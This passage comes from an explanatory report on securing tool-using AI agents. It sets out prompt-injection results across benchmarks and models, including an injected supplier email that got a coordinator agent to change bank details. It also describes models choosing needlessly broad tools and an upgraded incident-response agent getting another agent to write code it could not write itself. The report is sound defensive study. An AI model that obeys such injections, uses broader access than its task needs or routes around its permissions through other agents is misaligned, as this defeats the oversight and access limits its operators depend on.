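Ordinary access control checks each request separately, so it can't catch a leak that combines two permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it to a stranger.

Muruaga's gateway records the kinds of action an agent has taken during the session. Once the agent has read confidential material, the gateway can block it from sending anything outside. A second list of forbidden sequences covers less direct leaks, such as copying the material into a new file and then sending it to an internal account.

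Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the outcome requires some pair of actions and that pair is on the list. Whichever of the two comes second, the gateway already has the first on record and refuses. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The list covers every outcome the company wants to prevent.
- The gateway considers one action at a time, so that two agents can't each take half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.
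- The list stays fixed during a session.
- Nobody has compromised the gateway itself.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from it, 39.9% succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of the benchmark's 510 direct attacks succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action with harmful details and the list blocks only combinations.

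Many legitimate jobs also require the forbidden pair of actions. For example, a lawyer's assistant has to read a confidential contract and send it to the client. Muruaga therefore lets whoever starts a session declare a task that permits both actions, which lifts the ban on that pair until the session ends. An attacker who reaches the assistant during that session faces one fewer barrier while the contract is open.

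Two permissions that are harmful in combination may also belong to different agents. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents for a small firm's accounts. Only one could read suppliers' email, and another, the coordinator, could change suppliers' bank details. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two by itself. Alhindi then sent an email that appeared to come from a real supplier, with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. Other agents passed the note to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator made the change.

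Alhindi fixed this by replacing the agent that read email with a simple program that extracts the supplier, the total and the invoice and order numbers. In another 40 runs, none of the note reached an agent. The firm keeps its automated payments but loses anything else a supplier might write, such as a question about a late delivery.

### Attack success and lost work in other tests

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, because a gateway could stop every attack by refusing every request. Two tests from November 2026 include at least some of these measurements.

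Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, asked a language model to plan each AgentDojo task before the agent had read any outside text. Ordinary software then compared the agent's calls with the plan, including their order and details such as the recipient. Shavit also tested a simpler defence built into AgentDojo, in which a model chooses the tools for a task in advance and the agent gets no others. This defence did nearly as well against attacks and, unlike the detailed plan, did not reduce the agent's usefulness. The plan's rules about the order of calls reduced usefulness the most, because agents often do legitimate work in an unexpected order.

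Shavit applied the plan to records of an older agent's runs rather than to a live agent. The results depend on the assumption that an agent gives up when software blocks a call, and the case of the failed upload makes that doubtful. They also can't show whether an agent would still have finished its task after the software wrongly blocked a call.

Alhindi ran agents live on AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks. In one condition, the agent could use every function. In the other, it could use only the functions that AgentDojo's own solution to the task required. The model saw the full list of functions in both conditions, so the difference came from which ones seL4, a small operating-system core, allowed it to call.

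| Test | Attack success before limits | Attack success after limits | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, simple tool filter | 45.7% | 6.5% | No loss |
| Shavit, full plan | 45.7% | 3.3% | 40% of tasks had at least one call flagged |
| Alhindi, model free to obey or resist | 48% | 7% | Tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% without an attack, and from 46% to 43% during one |
| Alhindi, attacker controls the agent | 99.6% | 27% | Not measured |

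The drop Alhindi measured, from 68% to 58%, was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss. Alhindi also took the limits from the solutions, so they were about as well chosen as they could be. An administrator who has to set permissions before knowing what users will ask for would probably grant more.

Every attack that succeeded under Alhindi's limits used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money because the user wanted to pay a bill, and it paid the attacker. Removing that function would also have prevented the user from paying the bill. The company would need a rule about who can receive payments, or a reviewer who checks the recipient.

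The last row of the table is Alhindi's equivalent of Muruaga's experiment. A script replaced the model and made every call the attacker needed. The limits stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that had worked without them. The other 67, about 27% of all 249 cases, were within the agent's permissions. When a real model made the decisions under the same limits, only 7% of attacks succeeded, because the model didn't carry out many of the attacks that the permissions would have allowed.

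## How much the model changes the result under the same permissions

The real model in Alhindi's test carried out only some of the attacks its permissions allowed, and a different model might have carried out more or fewer. Other experiments have kept the tools and tasks the same and changed the model, with and without an attacker.

### Choosing a broader tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced ToolPrivBench in June 2026. The benchmark tests whether an agent uses more powerful tools than it needs when there is no attacker. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools that can all do the job, but three of the tools have needlessly broad powers. To answer a question about someone's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another also opens the person's email and files. Two AI models checked that every tool was sufficient,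 and human reviewers discarded unclear cases. Without those checks, an agent might have had a good reason to pick the broad tool.

The test software also made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, in which it could retry the same tool, switch to another narrow one or move to a broad one. A scenario counted against the agent if the agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

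The eleven models used broad tools at very different rates. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, used one in 64.9% of scenarios. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet all stayed below 10%, with Claude at about 14 of 544 scenarios, or 2.6%, based on the results by type of risk. Size explains only part of the difference, since Qwen3.5-397B is about fifty times as large as Qwen3-8B and still used a broad tool in about a third of scenarios.

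Some models chose broad tools mostly after narrower ones had failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in another 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Some of those choices look defensible, since an engineer whose first two tools had failed might also use the administrator's tool. But real agents often run into connection errors. If every tool in the test had worked, GPT-5.2's measured rate of choosing broad tools would have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%.

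A model's average can also differ from how it behaves on a particular job. DeepSeek-v3.2 used broad tools in 25.4% of coding scenarios but 46.4% of those about running servers and cloud services. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to extend an action to extra users or systems.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of broad tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* applied such training to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a standard test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's use of broad tools fell slightly. A customer therefore can't infer much about a model's tool choice from a developer's refusal figures. Telling the model to prefer narrow tools worked better, though less well once tools began to fail. Training aimed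 specifically at tool choice cut Qwen3-8B's use of broad tools to 27%, with almost no loss on general tests.

The tools were simulated, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Anthropic alone has released several, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the percentages don't show how the models a company would buy today behave. Removing the broad tools avoids the problem for a fixed task, but a general assistant needs them for some tasks, and then much depends on which model is choosing the tools.

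### A new model in an unchanged agent

Anthropic saw the effect of changing the model in its own incident-response agent, which company reviewers had approved to read logs, post in Slack and create documents. Clinton recounts that in November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing anything else, including its tools, permissions and prompts.

During an incident immediately afterwards, the agent found the cause of the fault in a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed. That completed its assigned work, and the engineer had not yet arrived. Staff later read in the agent's logged reasoning that it had considered whether to fix the problem itself. It had no permission to change code, but another of Anthropic's agents did and took requests through Slack. The incident-response agent asked that agent to write the fix, which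 it had not done before, and the other agent wrote it.

The upgrade did not change the first agent's permissions, so a list of them would have been identical before and after. The agent had always been able to post Slack messages, but this one went to an agent that could write code. An inventory that followed messages from one agent to the next would have shown this route under either model, so the upgrade also revealed a gap in the original review. The gap was easy to miss because Opus 4 apparently never used the route.

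Several things still limited the damage. The second agent could only upload a proposed change, and a person had to review it before it reached production. The request was also in a Slack channel, where staff could see it. Clinton thinks the worst outcome would have been a code change that contained a line from the production logs. That seems a little optimistic, because a bad fix could do more harm than a leaked log line if a tired engineer approved it. The estimate depends on the reviewer paying attention, and many testers in Anthropic's approval study didn't pay attention.

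This is one episode, described by the company that makes the model, and Clinton does not say how many incidents Opus 4 had handled without doing the same. The new behaviour was also useful, and Anthropic now relies on it regularly. Clinton advises limiting an agent's access and actions instead of relying on beliefs about what the current model can't do. He also expects newer models to make elaborate prompts unnecessary. When developers remove those prompts, they also remove any control that existed only in them.

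The incident-response agent stayed within its permissions, but models also differ widely in how often they use access that nobody granted them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as "much less likely than recent models" to act outside its boundaries.

### Whether more capable models are easier to hijack

Opus 4.5 found a new use for its permissions while trying to help. Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are also more useful to attackers.

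*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) provides evidence that the model changes the result even when permissions are the same. Zhang, Fu and colleagues gave four models the same 122 tools, which worked with real services for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 attacks, and gave a plausible reason for carrying out each attack. The researchers then tested each model on 500 combinations of request and attack, with no added defences.

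Every model ran in two designs. In the step-by-step design, the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. In the other, it writes a complete plan before it starts. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
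| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because a model that follows complex instructions well is easier to manipulate. Their results fit that explanation only in the step-by-step design. When the agents planned first, DeepSeek-v3 went from the lowest rate to the highest, and GPT-5 had the lowest. They suggest that more capable models are also better at keeping to a plan. If so, the same ability can help or hurt depending on how the developer runs the agent. Four models from four developers are also too few to separate the effect of ability from other differences in their training.

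In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, improving the safeguards around the model changed the result more than switching models did. Anthropic compared four of its models in the same browser product, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5, so a newer model was sometimes better and sometimes no different. With the improved safeguards, the rates for all four fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%.

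Later models did better still. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from successful attacks in public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues ran. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 6.5% chance of succeeding against Claude Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against the best rival model and between 24% and 53% against most others. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported that the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 had improved too.

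These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues compared four models from different developers at one point in time, none of them Anthropic's. Anthropic compared successive models of its own, which it had been training to resist injection. Greater ability might generally make models easier to manipulate, and Anthropic's training might more than offset that effect.

The attacks also differed, which could explain much of the gap between 90% and 1%. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker for coding tasks, and in 2026 it trained a stronger version. On the same 40 test scenarios, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the old version to 90.93% with the new one. A figure for how often a model follows hidden instructions means little without a description of the attacker. Running both teams' attacks on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from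 the models.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower presumably because some situations were much harder to attack than others.

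Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account. Willison describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email agent running on Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks the developers' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### One model in coding, browsing and desktop work

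The same model can have very different success rates depending on where it works. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards only reduced it to 57.1%.

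By September, coding had become the weak point. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four newer Claude models with extended reasoning on and no injection-specific safeguards. All figures come from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
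| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Comparing models within a column is more reliable than comparing columns, because the tests differed. For coding and computer use, the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. For the browser, Anthropic reused attacks that red-teamers had written against an older model, Opus 4.7, and allowed ten attempts per scenario. The browser figures could be lower because those attacks were not designed for these models. Anthropic describes the coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, partly because each attempt on a real target risks detection.

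No model is best in every setting. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browsing but much worse than Fable 5.1 when controlling a computer. An assessor who knew only that one model was "more robust" could choose the wrong one for the job.

The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the product passes requests to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic's filters judge that they may involve hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the stronger test. Every successful attack in both tests was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and obeyed none of the hidden instructions.

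Fable 5.1 can be hijacked too. In the browser test, 8 of the 29 successful attacks were against it. It may also have faced fewer of the most aggressive attacks, because the filters sent requests that looked like hacking to Opus 4.8. Customers get whichever model answers, so an inventory entry that lists only "Fable 5.1" leaves out Opus 4.8, which can use the same tools and was the model that attackers hijacked in these coding tests.

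Safeguards change the models' ranking again. Anthropic's *probes* inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the stronger coding test, they cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5, so Fable 5.1 went from much more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 to slightly less. In the browser, probes combined with a check on the agent's actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and all but one on Fable 5.

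A model's resistance to injection is also a poor guide to whether it will refuse malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5, but refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A company worried about malicious instructions in strangers' emails could therefore reasonably choose a different model from a company worried about dishonest employees, even if both would connect the model to the same systems.

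### What an assessment misses if it ignores the model

An assessor who considered only connections would rate all eleven models in ToolPrivBench the same. That rating may be fair for the worst outcome, since a hijacked agent with permission to delete a folder can delete it whichever model it runs on, but it is a poor guide to how often anything goes wrong. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 about 22 times as often as against Sonnet 5.

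If the probability of an attack and the damage per record stay the same, a 22-fold drop in the attack success rate reduces the expected loss as much as cutting the records within reach from 22,000 to 1,000. But the gain from a better model is less dependable than the gain from limiting access. In coding, the earlier attacker succeeded about 32 times as often against Fable 5 as against Sonnet 5, while the stronger attacker succeeded only about 4.5 times as often. A stronger attacker still can't get records that the agent's account can't open, unless it also finds a fault in the access controls.

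Some assessors leave the model out of the assessment by assuming that it will do whatever an attacker wants. This is a sensible way to estimate severity, and it spares them from guessing a success rate that the next attacker could prove wrong. But they still have to imagine what a capable model could do with its permissions, and Anthropic's own reviewers did not foresee one agent asking another for code. David C advises treating an injection as if the attacker had been given the assistant's tools. This helps because a human intruder with a Slack account would soon think of asking someone else for help.

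If the provider chooses the model for each request, as Anthropic does with its fallback, it is harder to arrange a review after each change of model, similar to the review after a connector gains new tools. Testing the finished product with its real tools and filters removes the need to guess which model will answer. Such tests can miss rare behaviour, so Anthropic normally enables an agent for a small group first and monitors the records of what it does before giving more people access. Its staff used those records to find out why the incident-response agent had asked for a fix.
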